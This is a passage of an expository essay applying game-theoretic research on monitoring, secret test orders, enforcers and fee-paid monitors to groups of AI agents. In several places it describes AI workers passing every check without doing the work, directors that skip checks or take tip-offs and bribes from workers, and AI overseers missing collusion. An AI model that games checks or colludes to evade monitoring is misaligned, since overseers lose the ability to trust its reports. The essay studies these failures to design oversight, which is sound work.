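Rahman was answering a question from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who proposed in 1972 that the monitor should own the firm and keep whatever is left after paying the workers. In Rahman's model, Robinson would be a bad monitor if he owned the firm, because he would have to pay Friday's wage himself and so would never verify Friday's work once it was done. Friday can't be the owner either, because he would have to set the trick questions for Robinson himself, and could avoid paying Robinson by disobeying his own instructions.

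### Why nobody has to watch the watcher's watcher

A monitor needs a monitor, who needs another, and so on. Rahman's general theorem, which covers any finite number of agents and actions, shows where this regress stops. In the theorem, a deviation is detectable if it changes the probabilities of what the agents report for at least one combination of actions they might be told to take. Exact enforcement of an outcome, unlike approximate enforcement, requires every profitable deviation to be detectable through combinations that the outcome itself includes. An outcome in which Friday always works and Robinson always rests can't be enforced exactly, because Friday's shirking can be detected only if Robinson monitors, and he never does.

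Secret instructions make this condition much easier to meet, because different actions by Friday can expose different deviations by Robinson. If Robinson rests instead of monitoring, a secret order to Friday to shirk exposes a report of "worked", and an order to work exposes a report of "shirked". If payments depended only on the report, and everyone knew that Friday worked 90% of the time, Robinson could rest, report "worked" at random 90% of the time, and produce the same statistics as an honest monitor.

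An outcome can be virtually enforced, whatever the agents' preferences, only if every departure from it is detectable by something that another agent could occasionally do, though departures from the monitoring itself need not be detectable. If a shortcut changes the monitor's reports, payments can discourage it. If the shortcut never changes the probability of any report, whatever the workers do, it catches defectors just as well as the official method, and the group can allow it. For example, a director that finds an easier way to read logs does no harm if it still reports exactly the same things. The monitor might then take a shortcut from the shortcut, but the same argument applies, and the series must end because the monitor has finitely many actions.

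The theorem's conditions are stricter for the workers. In one of Rahman's examples, Friday can also play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson and never leaves Friday worse off than working would. No contract can then get Friday to work, even approximately. An AI worker might likewise fail to do the job but produce output that passes every check the director can make. Testing the director more won't help, because the director already reports accurately what it sees.

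The planted deviation also means that Friday leaves some work undone. Rahman suggests replacing it with something harmless, such as ordering Friday to change the colour of his socks. For software, the equivalent would be an odd but harmless phrase in a log. A monitor that reports the phrase must have opened the log, but it could have searched for odd phrases and ignored the work, so a harmless mark is a weaker test than a real fault.

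### When the director misreads what it sees

Robinson's observations are perfect, but the inspector in Li (2012), *A Folk Theorem with Virtually Enforceable Actions*, privately receives only a noisy signal. Suppose the signal is good 90% of the time when the worker works and 20% of the time when it shirks. An inspector who doesn't look has to invent results, and without knowing the worker's orders it can choose only one overall rate of good ones. No single rate matches both 90% and 20%, so its reports will differ statistically from those of an inspector who looks.

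It shows up only over many reports, so dismissing a director at the first mismatch is a poor rule. In the group of ten, a director that never looks contradicts the secret orders in 11% of its reports, while an honest director that misreads one job in ten contradicts them in 10%. If the honest director misread 15% of jobs, in line with the best accuracy in the *POIROT* experiment, its record would be worse than that of the director that never looks.

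Rahman's payments are better suited to this problem because they give extra weight to the rare reports that an idle monitor gets wrong. If Robinson misreads a fraction e of what he sees, he earns 2(1−e) on average by looking and still 1 by guessing. Multiplying his payments by 1/(1−2e) restores his incentive to look. This raises them by 25% at an error rate of 10% and by 43% at 15%.

When a report contradicts the instructions, either the worker disobeyed or the inspector made the report up, so the mediator in Li's example penalises both, much as mutual checkers punish both parties to a mismatch. If signals are noisy, the mediator sometimes penalises two honest agents, which adds another loss. This loss does not vanish in a one-off encounter, even when inspections become very rare, but it can in a long relationship if the mediator judges many periods together.

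Li shows that patient players can do this without a mediator. Suppose they want inspection in 5% of periods and work in 90%. Over 1,000 periods, the rules might require the inspector to inspect between 49 and 51 times and the worker to work between 899 and 901 times. Each secretly picks a plan at random within these limits. At the end, both announce everything they did and saw, and their later payoffs depend on how well their accounts agree. The rules allow a small margin because if the worker had to work exactly 900 times, the inspector could count the periods and predict the last ones without looking. The group no longer has to trust anyone, but the scheme again requires long counts, players who randomize on their own, and great patience.

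### Tip-offs and bribes

Friday can defeat Rahman's contract by telling Robinson what his instructions were. Robinson then knows the right answer without looking, and Friday does not have to work. In the group of ten, a worker could tell the director that it has no orders to defect, and then defect. The director reports "all well", which matches the instructions, so no test will expose either of them. Together they gain 1 from the defection and 0.5 from skipping the director's look.

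Rahman calls this a notable weakness and offers partial defences. Robinson may ignore such tips, in which case Friday gains nothing by giving them. Rahman also gives a modified payment table under which Friday loses nothing by lying to Robinson about his own orders, which makes a free tip worthless. But no payment table for two agents can stop Robinson from buying the information. Rahman says that adding a second worker would make it possible to deter collusion too.

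A worker may also wait until the director catches it and then pay the director to stay silent. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, finds that the monitor and the culprit can always both gain from this deal unless the monitor's reward for reporting is at least as large as the culprit's penalty plus the monitor's own expected loss from a false accusation. In the group of ten, a worker loses 19 when the director reports it, far more than the 4.5 the director's whole post is worth.

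The director can even infer from a bribe offer that the defection was not a test, since a worker ordered to defect has nothing to hide. One remedy is to plant bribes too. Rahman cites police departments that set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would try to arrange paid protection. If the bribe is 19 and the director loses its post for accepting a planted one, it refuses as long as at least 81% of such offers are tests. This is feasible while real defections are rare, because nearly all offers are then planted, but it becomes much harder once defection is common.

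Adding more monitors does not solve the problem. In Strulovici's model, one monitor investigates a possible crime, and each later monitor investigates the previous one's accusation. Investigations cost money and sometimes fail, and any monitor can hide a finding in return for a bribe. A monitor will resist bribes only if its reward is at least as large as the penalty its report would impose. But because a made-up accusation may not be exposed, the penalty for making one must exceed the reward to deter it. The next monitor, whose report would impose that penalty, must then receive an even larger reward.

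Suppose each monitor investigates honestly half the time and accuses without investigating the other half, and nine in ten investigations succeed. A made-up accusation then leads to a penalty 95% of the time, so rewards must grow by about 5% with every link in the chain, reaching 13 times their starting size at the fiftieth link. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in a chain free of collusion investigates truthfully. Planted deviations avoid this particular problem because the right answer is known in advance and no further monitor has to find it.

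A director can be honest and still miss collusion among the workers. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) cites work by Kaushik and colleagues in which AI agents acting as overseers failed to flag collusion that other agents carried on in public channels. A group could measure this failure by secretly ordering two workers to collude and counting how often the director reports them.

### False accusations

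If the group dismissed a director only for missing planted deviations, an idle director could pass every test by reporting every worker for defecting, and each innocent worker would lose 19. The group therefore also has to penalize the director for reporting that a worker defected against its orders. If the group dismisses the director for any mismatch between its report and the worker's orders, a blind accusation fails eight times in nine, so an idle director does better by reporting "all well", which the tests already deter.

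An honest director that sees a worker defect can't tell whether the worker was ordered to, and under this rule it keeps its post only if the worker was. The director reports the truth as long as orders are the more likely explanation. If one look in nine is a test, that holds while workers defect in fewer than one in eight of the other jobs, whether on purpose or by accident. Under Rahman's contract, truthful reporting survives more disobedience, because a correct "shirked" pays 10 and a correct "worked" pays only 1.11. Robinson gains by reporting shirking even when he thinks it more likely that Friday disobeyed. But he loses a payment each time Friday disobeys, so his rewards must be larger for him to keep looking.

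A director might also demand money from a worker in return for not accusing it. If the director carried out the threat, it would lose its post, worth 4.5, and the worker would lose 19. The director's own loss makes the threat doubtful, but a frightened worker might still pay. The group could suspend workers temporarily instead of excluding them permanently, much as Rahman's contract withholds only a single payment from Friday. Milder punishment requires more watching, though. If the worker's loss is half as large, the director has to look twice as often.

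Workers can also threaten the director. Guha (2012), in *Who Will Monitor the Monitors?*, describes "reverse extortion", in which unscrupulous clients threaten to smear a monitor's reputation unless it pays them. A worker in the group of ten could defect against its orders so that the director's truthful report counts as a mismatch. The worker would lose its own place by doing so, so the danger comes mainly from workers that are about to leave anyway. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study retaliation against a single informed monitor. The more closely an authority's actions follow the monitor's reports, the more easily the culprit can tell that it has been reported and carry out a threat. A lone director whose reports are public and decisive is badly exposed to such retaliation.

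### A director that the group cannot replace

Dismissal is a threat only if the group would go through with it. If no other agent can do the job, the ten workers lose up to 10 per period of income while the post is vacant, whereas forgiving one failed test costs them nothing immediately. If the director expects to be forgiven half the time, the required rate of testing doubles from 11% of looks to 22%. If it expects to be forgiven more than eight times in nine, even testing every look is not enough.

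Instead of dismissing the director, the group could withhold its fee. Ten periods without pay would cost the director about 3.8, nearly as much as dismissal, and the group would keep its monitor. Tests would only have to rise to 13% of looks. But a director already working without pay has little more to lose, so about half its looks would have to be tests at the start of those ten periods.

Guha studies the medieval trade fairs at Champagne, which lasted for centuries even though the authorities who policed the merchants had strong incentives to collude with cheats. Guha shows that honest policing can be stable if there is a rival fair and the merchants belong to guilds or other self-governing communities. Merchants could move to the rival fair, and the guilds could organise a joint boycott of corrupt authorities. Each departure also made the fair less attractive to the remaining merchants,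 which added to the authorities' punishment. For a group of AI agents, the nearest equivalent to the rival fair is a second agent able to take over as director at short notice. A fresh copy of the same model may not count, since it could well skip the same checks.

### Who gives the secret orders

Every version of the test so far, apart from Li's, needs a source that draws instructions at random and tells each agent only its own. The source must also be able to prove afterwards what it ordered. Otherwise any worker the director caught could say it was acting under orders, and a dishonest source could back it up. Rahman's 2009 draft describes this source as "a disinterested mediator or machine". A program could seal its orders in a record before each period and open the record afterwards, so that nobody could change them in between. But whoever runs the program could still leak the orders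 in advance.

The source must also have no stake in the outcome. If it paid the director out of its own funds, it would save money whenever it declared a mismatch. Rahman removes this temptation by adding a second worker, Saturday. The mediator usually tells both to work, but occasionally tells one, chosen at random, to shirk. Robinson pays each worker that he correctly reports as working. If he gets one worker's instructions wrong, he pays a penalty to the other, and if he gets both wrong, he pays both a very large penalty. All the money passes among the three agents, so the mediator neither gains nor loses by telling the truth about its instructions.

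Whoever orders the tests could still take a bribe. Strulovici points out that Rahman's scheme is vulnerable to corruption between the worker and the principal, who gives the orders. In the group of ten, a worker that the director has reported would pay up to 19 to have its defection falsely declared a test. The honest director would keep its post, so nobody would have a reason to complain. Sealing a record of the tests in advance prevents this deal, but a worker could still arrange a bribe before the record is sealed.

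Rahman also shows how Robinson and Friday could do without secret instructions. Friday decides at random whether to work and later tells the principal what he did, and Robinson earns his payment if their reports agree. The principal only has to pay out or withhold the money. But Friday must now be indifferent between working and shirking, as in random mutual checking, and he can still tell Robinson in advance what he is going to do.

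## Specialised enforcers whom the community keeps in line

A director only reports, so the rest of the group still has to carry out each punishment. An enforcer both observes a defection and punishes it directly, for example by cutting off the defector's computing power. Punishing is a burden on the enforcer, so it too needs a reason to do its job. In *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018), enforcers punish because the ordinary members all stop cooperating if an enforcer lets a defector off.

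### How defection spreads

The threat against the enforcer is a version of contagion, in which defection spreads because each victim then defects against everyone. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that contagion can sustain cooperation even when agents know only what has happened to them. Each period, every agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner that it can't identify. It cooperates until somebody defects in one of its games, and from then on it always defects. In a population of 100, a single defection turns about half the agents into defectors within six periods and nearly all of them within nine. A patient agent doesn't defect first, because the defection will soon spread back to it.

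Victims may not want to pass the defection on, however. In *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) considers an agent whose partner defects in the first period. The victim knows that at most one other agent has started defecting, so it can slow the collapse of cooperation by continuing to cooperate. This is more attractive the more patient the victim is. In Kandori's model, victims retaliate only if they lose a lot by cooperating with a defector, and in large populations that loss has to be implausibly large.

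Ellison solves this by making the punishment milder, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each period, a public lottery may trigger an amnesty, and everyone goes back to cooperating. Ellison sets the odds so that an agent that has seen no defection is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An agent that has seen one then prefers to defect, because one more defector makes less difference when others are already defecting.

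### Producers and an enforcer

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's simplest group consists of k producers and one enforcer, who all see everything that happens. Each period has two steps:

1. Each producer chooses an amount of effort, x. This costs it x and gives every other member, including the enforcer, a benefit f(x), which grows more and more slowly as x rises.
2. The enforcer can spend y on punishing a producer, which harms that producer by g(y).

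Under what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call one-time enforcer punishment, every producer contributes the same agreed effort. If one contributes less, the enforcer punishes it immediately and everybody carries on as before. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop working for ever. Two conditions keep this stable:

- A producer must lose at least as much from punishment as it saves by shirking: **x ≤ g(y)**.
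- The enforcer must lose at least as much from the end of cooperation as it saves by not punishing: **y ≤ δ/(1−δ) × k × f(x)**.

A patient enforcer is willing to punish much more harshly, because it bears the burden of a punishment once but benefits from the producers' work in every later period.

Consider an example with five agents, f(x) = 3√x and δ = 1/4. The example uses impatient agents because producers with a δ of 1/2 or more could reach the best possible effort here, 36, without an enforcer. If all five agents produce and any defection ends cooperation for good, each will contribute at most 9.

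If one of them becomes an enforcer that inflicts 1.5 units of harm for every unit it spends, the other four will contribute 36 each. A producer that shirks saves 36, but the enforcer then spends 24 to inflict 36 units of harm on it. An enforcer that refuses to punish saves the 24 but loses a benefit of 4 × 18 = 72 in every later period, which is worth 72 × 1/3 = 24 today.

### Why the producers carry on after a defection

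If the producers also punished a defector, by withdrawing their own work for a while, they would hurt the enforcer and weaken its willingness to punish, which depends on what it will receive afterwards.

Suppose the other three producers stop work for one period after a defection. The defector loses 3 × 18 = 54 next period, which is worth 13.5 today. The enforcer loses the same 13.5, so it will now spend only 10.5 on the punishment, and the harm it inflicts falls from 36 to 15.75. In total, the defector loses 29.25, which is less than the 36 it saves by shirking, so adding the boycott weakens deterrence.

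In general, each unit of benefit that the producers withdraw takes one unit from the defector directly. But it also reduces the enforcer's spending by one unit, which spares the defector g′(y), the harm that the last unit of spending would have done. One-time enforcer punishment therefore sustains the most cooperation if **g′(y) ≥ 1** at every level of punishment the enforcer would be willing to carry out. This condition doesn't depend on how productive the group's work is. When punishment is less effective than that, the best arrangement combines it with a partial or complete stoppage by the other producers, while the defector makes amends by working as usual.

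This table gives the highest effort that the group of five can sustain at different levels of effectiveness.

| Harm per unit spent | Response to a defection | Effort per producer | Total payoff of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | All stop for ever | 9 | 135 |
| 0.5 | Punishment and a one-period stoppage | 9.8 | 111 |
| 1 | Punishment alone | 16 | 128 |
| 1.5 | Punishment alone | 36 | 144 |

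An enforcer can raise cooperation and still leave the group worse off, because the group loses a producer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that appointing one raises cooperation when agents are patient, the group is large or punishment is effective. The gains may also be very uneven. In the last row, the enforcer earns 72, while each of the four producers earns 18, down from 27 without an enforcer. Agents that drew lots for the role would expect 28.8 each, so they might agree beforehand to appoint an enforcer, even though the four that lost the draw would end up worse off.

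Punishing a defector once also works better than spreading the punishment over several periods. If the punishment were spread out, a defector with punishment still to come would be less willing to go back to work, and a producer that shirked every period would suffer less in total.

The case for relying on the enforcer alone is weaker if producers can exclude only the defector. If taking one unit of benefit from the defector costs the enforcer only γ units, punishment without exclusion is best only if the enforcer inflicts at least 1/γ units of harm per unit spent, which is 4 units when γ = 0.25. For software agents that can simply refuse one sender's requests, γ would probably be close to zero, so they should nearly always combine punishment with exclusion.

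### When agents see only part of what happens

In the larger version of the model, the population splits at random each period into n teams, each with k producers and l enforcers. Producers choose their effort before they learn who is on their team, so they can't single anyone out, but the enforcers can identify a defector. If everyone still sees every team's results, the earlier conclusions hold. They hold even if each enforcer's punishment is less effective, because several enforcers punish the same defector. With l enforcers per team, it is enough for each to inflict 1/l units of harm per unit spent.

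If agents see only their own team, the sanction against an enforcer takes effect much more slowly. Under ordinary contagion, one producer that has stopped working can cause everyone it works with to stop. But a producer that stops working after seeing an enforcer fail may join a team with a diligent enforcer, which punishes it. Its new teammates see an ordinary defection and punishment, and carry on working. The collapse spreads only when a producer that has stopped working meets an enforcer that has stopped punishing.

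Suppose there are ten teams, each with one enforcer and two producers. After an enforcer's first failure, it has only about a one in five chance of working with either of the two witnesses in the next period, so about four times out of five nobody new finds out. Even so, Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that one-time enforcer punishment sustains more cooperation than contagion alone if punishment is effective enough or the agents are patient enough. The result for patient agents is of limited use, because very patient agents could sustain more effort than is good for the group under either arrangement.

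The delay disappears if agents can also see what happened in each teammate's most recent team, because an enforcer that fails to punish then begins to lose cooperation in the next period. One-time enforcer punishment then sustains as much effort as it would if everyone saw everything, as long as this effort is high enough for witnesses to be willing to stop working. It is also the best arrangement if the enforcers see everything and producers don't treat teammates differently based on who they are.

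When enforcers know less than producers, a more complicated scheme can sustain slightly more effort. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, a producer that shirks three times in a row in front of the same fellow producer but different enforcers suffers both punishment and contagion. The last enforcer still punishes because it doesn't know that cooperation is about to end. This raises the sustainable effort only from 493.827 to 493.830.

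### A third player who makes two strangers cooperate

An outsider can also enforce cooperation in a game it never sees. In *Third person enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma game* (Shichijo, 2012), players A and B meet only once, in the first period. In every later period, a third player, M, plays one of them, chosen with equal probability. Each player sees only its own games, and the discount factor δ is 3/4. Each player in a game gets 75 if both cooperate and 45 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets 10.

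Under contagion, if A defects against B, then B defects against M when they next meet, and M defects against both from then on. This almost deters A. Counting only the games it expects to play, A earns

- by cooperating throughout: 75 + 75 × δ/(2(1−δ)) = **187.5**
- by defecting throughout: 100 + 100 × δ/2 + 45 × δ²/(2(1−δ)) = **188.125**.

Defecting gives A 0.625 more than cooperating because A has an even chance of meeting M in the second period, before M knows anything is wrong, and can then collect 100 again. Contagion would deter defection if δ were at least 0.753.

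Shichijo's replacement adds a reward. If nobody has defected so far, and M plays one of the two in the second period and the other in the third, the player that had to wait until the third period may defect against M once. M still cooperates and receives only 10, and then everyone returns to cooperation. If M meets the same player in both periods, that player must cooperate as usual.

A has a one in four chance of receiving this extra 25 in the third period, which raises the value of cooperating to 191.016. Defecting in the first period is still worth at most 188.125, because M will have met a defection by the third period and won't give the reward. M accepts its bad game because refusing would end cooperation with the player it had cheated. It expects 235 in present and future payoffs if it cooperates in that game, and at most 225 if it doesn't.

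Victims here are willing to pass the defection on, unlike some victims in Kandori's model. If A has cheated B, B expects A to cheat M soon too, so holding back would only postpone the collapse of cooperation. B earns 167.5 by defecting against M immediately and at most 163.125 by cooperating first.

M therefore learns about the first game from how its partners treat it, without spending anything on monitoring. But the margins are small, and the players have to know exactly which period they are in. If M mistook a permitted defection for a violation, it would end cooperation with two honest partners.

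### Whether the group would really stop cooperating

As with the grim trigger, no producer gains by going back to work alone once the others have stopped. But the producers would together gain a great deal by forgiving the enforcer. In the group of five, stopping for ever destroys a total payoff of 144 per period, while overlooking one unpunished defection would cause no further loss. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that other economists have criticised contagion for this reason.

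Even a moderate chance of forgiveness can leave the group worse off than having no enforcer. If the enforcer expects the group to forgive it half the time, it will spend only half as much on a punishment. The producers' effort then falls from 36 to 9, which is no more than five producers could sustain without an enforcer. The group's total payoff drops to 108, compared with 135 if it had never appointed one.

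The threat is easier to believe when the sanction harms the group less. If each team has several enforcers that can punish each other, producers need to stop work for only one period after an enforcer fails, while the other enforcers punish it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also suggest a hierarchy in which each level of enforcers punishes the one below, and cooperation ends only if every level fails. Groups could also replace an enforcer, as they can a director, or discipline it through fees or votes.

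To notice that the enforcer has failed, the producers must also see both the defection and the missing punishment. In this model, team members see each other's effort without using any resources. If monitoring took resources, an enforcer could stop doing it, as an idle director can. Secretly ordering some producers to defect would expose this, but only if other producers checked whether a punishment followed, which would also take resources.

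Enforcers can also extort the producers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the same threat would deter this, since an enforcer with a large stake in future cooperation has a strong reason not to endanger it. Their argument holds only if extortion is as visible as a failure to punish, which seems optimistic when the victim is afraid to complain.

### Collapses that start by mistake

Enforcers make an accidental collapse of cooperation much rarer. Suppose each agent accidentally fails to do its part 1% of the time. Cooperation among five producers that rely on contagion alone would collapse after about 20 periods on average. With four producers and an enforcer, a collapse requires a producer and the enforcer to fail in the same period, which happens about once in 2,500 periods.

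A permanently faulty agent is more dangerous than one that occasionally slips. If one of the four producers never works, the enforcer must spend 24 every period on punishing it and receives only 3 × 18 = 54 from the others. The prospect of keeping the remaining 30 in every future period is worth only 10 today, less than the 24 needed for the next punishment. The enforcer therefore stops punishing, and the other three producers respond by no longer working. A group of AI agents using this arrangement would need a way to expel a broken member.

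Honest work can also fail and look like defection. Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave such noise to later research, but Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, measure how much it harms cooperation when a community relies on contagion without enforcers. In their model, a job can succeed only if both partners cooperate, and even then it sometimes fails. Agents in a large population see each new partner's record of successes and failures. A failure turns an agent into a permanent defector only with some probability, which makes contagion more tolerant of accidents.

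With mutual cooperation worth 1, mutual defection worth 0 and an extra gain of 0.5 from cheating a cooperator, their formulas give these maximum average payoffs for long-lived agents:

| Honest jobs that fail | Fixed pair | Large population | Large population that can refuse partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 12% | 0.93 | 0 | 0.87 |

Only the partners' own bad luck can end cooperation in a fixed pair, but in a large population an agent can also incur a failure by meeting another agent that has started defecting. Defection therefore spreads to agents whose own honest work never failed. At this level of temptation, cooperation becomes impossible once more than one honest job in nine fails. The figures for large populations assume that two partners never settle for mutual defection when cooperating would also be stable and better for both.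 Without that assumption, a large population can sometimes do as well as a fixed pair.

The last column shows how much of the damage comes from the spread. If agents can refuse to work with a known defector, and a refusal doesn't count as a failure, an unlucky agent loses future work but no longer harms its partners.

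## Monitors paid by fees or chosen by those they serve

A director looks because it might fail a secret test, and an enforcer punishes because the group would otherwise stop working. A group can also motivate monitors by letting them keep part of what their work saves, hiring them for a fee, making them compete for clients, rewarding whoever finds a violation, or choosing monitors with a reputation to lose. Each arrangement removes the need for some testing, but it also gives somebody a new way to cheat.

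### Why one monitor costs less than many

The best-known case is banking. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, explained banks as monitors that watch borrowers for many small lenders. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) called this "an entirely new approach to understanding banks" in its background to the 2022 economics prize.

*Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond 1996) gives a simplified version with numbers. A firm needs $1 million, and 10,000 lenders have $100 each. Its project will be worth $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million otherwise, but only the firm sees which. Finding out costs each lender $200, so if they all did it they would spend $2 million, twice the size of the loan. Lenders who don't monitor can only demand a fixed repayment and close the firm if it pays less. To earn 5% on average, they must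 demand $1.3125 million. The firm can't pay that when the project is worth only $1 million, so one time in five they close it and destroy the project's value.

A banker who checks on behalf of all the lenders can accept $1 million when that is all the firm has, and let the firm carry on. The lenders, now depositors, can't see whether the banker checked, so they treat the banker as they would have treated the firm and close the bank if it fails to pay them a fixed sum. With a single loan, using a banker doesn't help, because the bank fails whenever the project does badly. With two independent loans, the good one can cover the bad one. The bank then fails only if both do badly, which happens 4% of the time, and it can lend at 18.875%, compared with the 31.25% that lenders would have to charge without a banker. The banker has a reason to check because checking saves the bank when one loan goes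 bad, and the banker keeps whatever remains after paying the depositors.

The banker with two loans must still earn about $60,800 per loan beyond the cost of checking. As the number of independent loans grows, the total repaid becomes predictable, a banker who checks almost never fails, and this extra profit shrinks towards zero. Depositors then only need to know whether they were repaid. Diamond warns that real borrowers tend to fail together, which limits the saving. A monitor that guaranteed the work of ten copies of one language model would have the same problem, since the other copies may well fail at the same tasks as the first.

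### Selling a verdict to two firms

In *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game*, Sanktjohanser (2020) studies a monitor that sells its findings. Two firms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 1 per period if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a firm that defects alone earns 1 + g. They see only a public signal, such as a market price, that is too noisy to support any cooperation. A self-interested monitor makes them a take-it-or-leave-it offer that specifies the probability k of catching a defection and the fee F that each firm must pay per period.

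If both accept, each period runs as follows in Sanktjohanser (2017), a working paper also called *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game*:

1. Each firm privately chooses whether to cooperate and whether to pay.
2. The monitor sees who paid. It catches a defection with probability k and never mistakes cooperation for defection.
3. It publicly announces either that all is in order or that somebody cheated.
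4. After a report of cheating, both firms defect but go on paying, until the monitor gives the all-clear. It delays this long enough, on average, to cancel all the future profit of a firm it has caught.

Two temptations limit what the monitor can ask for. A firm could defect and stop paying at the same moment. It would collect 1 + g once and nothing afterwards, because the monitor always notices missing money. Measured as an average per period, staying in the deal is better if

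1 − F ≥ (1−δ)(1+g).

Alternatively, a firm could pay the fee and cheat only the other firm. It gains g and risks its future income with probability k, so the monitor must offer

k ≥ (1−δ)g / (δ(1−F)).

The monitor charges the highest fee that the first condition allows, which leaves each firm with (1−δ)(1+g). If g = 1, the contracts look like this:

| Discount factor | Fee per firm | Each firm keeps | Defections the monitor must catch |
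|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 83% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 56% |

Sanktjohanser shows that cooperation is possible if the cost of monitoring is low enough, although in this example δ must also exceed 1/2. Sanktjohanser also proves that the monitor likes these cooperative equilibria best, a result that the working paper only conjectured. In the equilibria the monitor likes best, firms earn less the more patient they are.

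In the third result, firms earn less as they become more patient, even though patience normally helps cooperation. This happens because a firm's share equals what it could gain by defecting once, and a one-time gain matters less to a patient firm. Impatience gives a firm some bargaining power, since the monitor must charge it less to keep it from defecting. As patience rises, less monitoring is needed and the three parties' combined payoff rises slightly, but the monitor's payoff rises by more than that. All this depends on the monitor proposing the terms. If the firms propose them, their payoffs rise with patience, so a group of agents that hires a monitor should try to write the contract itself.

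The cooperators in this model form a cartel, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. Sanktjohanser had in mind legal trades that used the mafia as a monitor. In Chicago in the 1930s, pasta makers had to buy a label for every package from a mafioso called Calabrese, who could then track their output. He charged 0.25 cents a pound. Pasta sold for 7.5 to 9 cents a pound in the cartel's area and about 6.5 cents elsewhere, so he took between a tenth and a quarter of the mark-up. On Long Island in the 1980s, garbage collectors paid the mafia about $400,000 a year out of estimated profits of over $10 million.

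Sanktjohanser attributes these low fees to the firms' impatience, since many had no spare equipment and little access to credit. The explanation fits, but it rests on a few cases, and a racketeer might also keep fees low so that nobody goes to the police. The equations are the same for a cartel as for an honest work team. Rival sellers' pricing agents could therefore hire a monitor on the same terms, and a better monitor would then make the sellers' customers worse off.

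The model also assumes that the monitor sticks to the k it promised. Sanktjohanser justifies this by arguing that traders can see how much time the mafiosi spend at the market. Buyers can't see how much time a software monitor spends working, so they would have to test it, as a group does with a director.

### Ratings from monitors that compete

Competition might keep monitors from being lazy, even if no one tests them. In Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016), *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, two monitors sell ratings to members of a large population. Members meet in random pairs, and one of each pair decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help the other. Some members always help and some never do. The rest are clients, who pay a monitor for ratings and help only those it rates as good.

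A monitor watches each encounter with probability q, at a cost that rises without limit as q approaches 1. It makes up the other ratings at no cost, matching the share of members who are good. If 90% are good, it rates an unwatched member good 90% of the time. Occasionally one monitor tries a slightly different fee or probability of watching. Clients then vote according to how well each monitor's clients are doing, without having to verify any ratings. The monitor with fewer votes copies its rival before any client leaves.

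A monitor rates what it sees by an assessment rule, which determines how an action changes an agent's reputation. Nakamura and Dieckmann compare three:

| What the member did | SCORING | MILD | STERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |
| Helped a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |

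Under SCORING, cooperation collapses even if every member starts as a client, because clients lose their good reputation when they refuse to help defectors. MILD and STERN can both sustain cooperation, and monitoring can develop even if there is none at first. But this requires enough clients at the start, and clients must respond to differences between monitors faster than they change their own behaviour. In one set of runs, where the recipient of help gained ten times what the helper gave up, cooperation became established when 50% of members began as clients but not when 30% did.

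STERN can stabilise cooperation with fewer initial clients and weaker competition between the monitors than MILD requires. One likely reason is that STERN marks down members who help everybody but never pay for a rating, while MILD lets them keep a good reputation. STERN also wins when the two compete, because MILD's clients help STERN's clients more often than STERN's clients help them.

The population nevertheless cooperates less under STERN than under MILD. Suppose one monitor rates A as good and the other, by mistake, rates A as bad. B consults the first monitor and helps A. Under STERN, the first monitor approves, but the second marks B down for helping a bad member, so the monitors now disagree about B too. As such disagreements spread, clients need very accurate ratings, and monitors watch almost everything even when watching is costly. Under MILD, neither monitor marks B down for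 helping A. Monitors can watch less as watching becomes more costly, and cooperation stays higher, though it survives only if each act of help brings a bigger benefit than STERN requires.

Clients therefore vote for the monitor that gives them an edge over other members, even though the whole population would do better with its rival. STERN is also vulnerable, because SCORING can displace it and ruin cooperation if there are many defectors, although MILD in turn beats SCORING.

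The votes also don't ensure that monitors can cover their costs. In Nakamura and Dieckmann's equations, the fee settles at a level that depends only on how sharply clients respond to differences between monitors, not on the cost of watching. In one of their settings, an act of help costs 1 and the fee falls to 0.01. Even if everybody is a client, each monitor takes in 0.005, while watching costs it 0.01 × q/(1−q), where q is the share of encounters it watches. It therefore loses money if it watches more than a third of all encounters. The monitors in the model compare their earnings only with each other and cannot quit, whereas real ones would leave or stop watching.

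### Tokens for whoever finds a violation

Some groups are too large and change too often to hire a monitor. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes how members of such a group can monitor each other in return for tokens. Its example is a website where agents post content, some of which breaks the rules. Each post requires a token, and tokens have no other use. A post is worth 1 to the agent that makes it. Checking a post takes some effort, but once a checker finds a violation, anyone can confirm it with almost none.

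Suppose first that a fraction b of posts break the rules by accident.

- An agent that wants to post pays one token to another agent, chosen at random from those below a maximum holding.
- Every agent with fewer than k tokens volunteers to check the post, and a random draw picks one of them.
- If the checker finds a violation, the system discards the post, and a randomly chosen agent that can afford it pays the checker 1/b tokens. If the checker finds nothing, it earns nothing.

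If one post in five is bad, finding a bad post earns five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. The agents pay each other directly because a central bank would let the number of tokens drift. After a run of checks that found few bad posts, there would be too few tokens for agents to post, and after a run that found many, nobody would need to volunteer to check.

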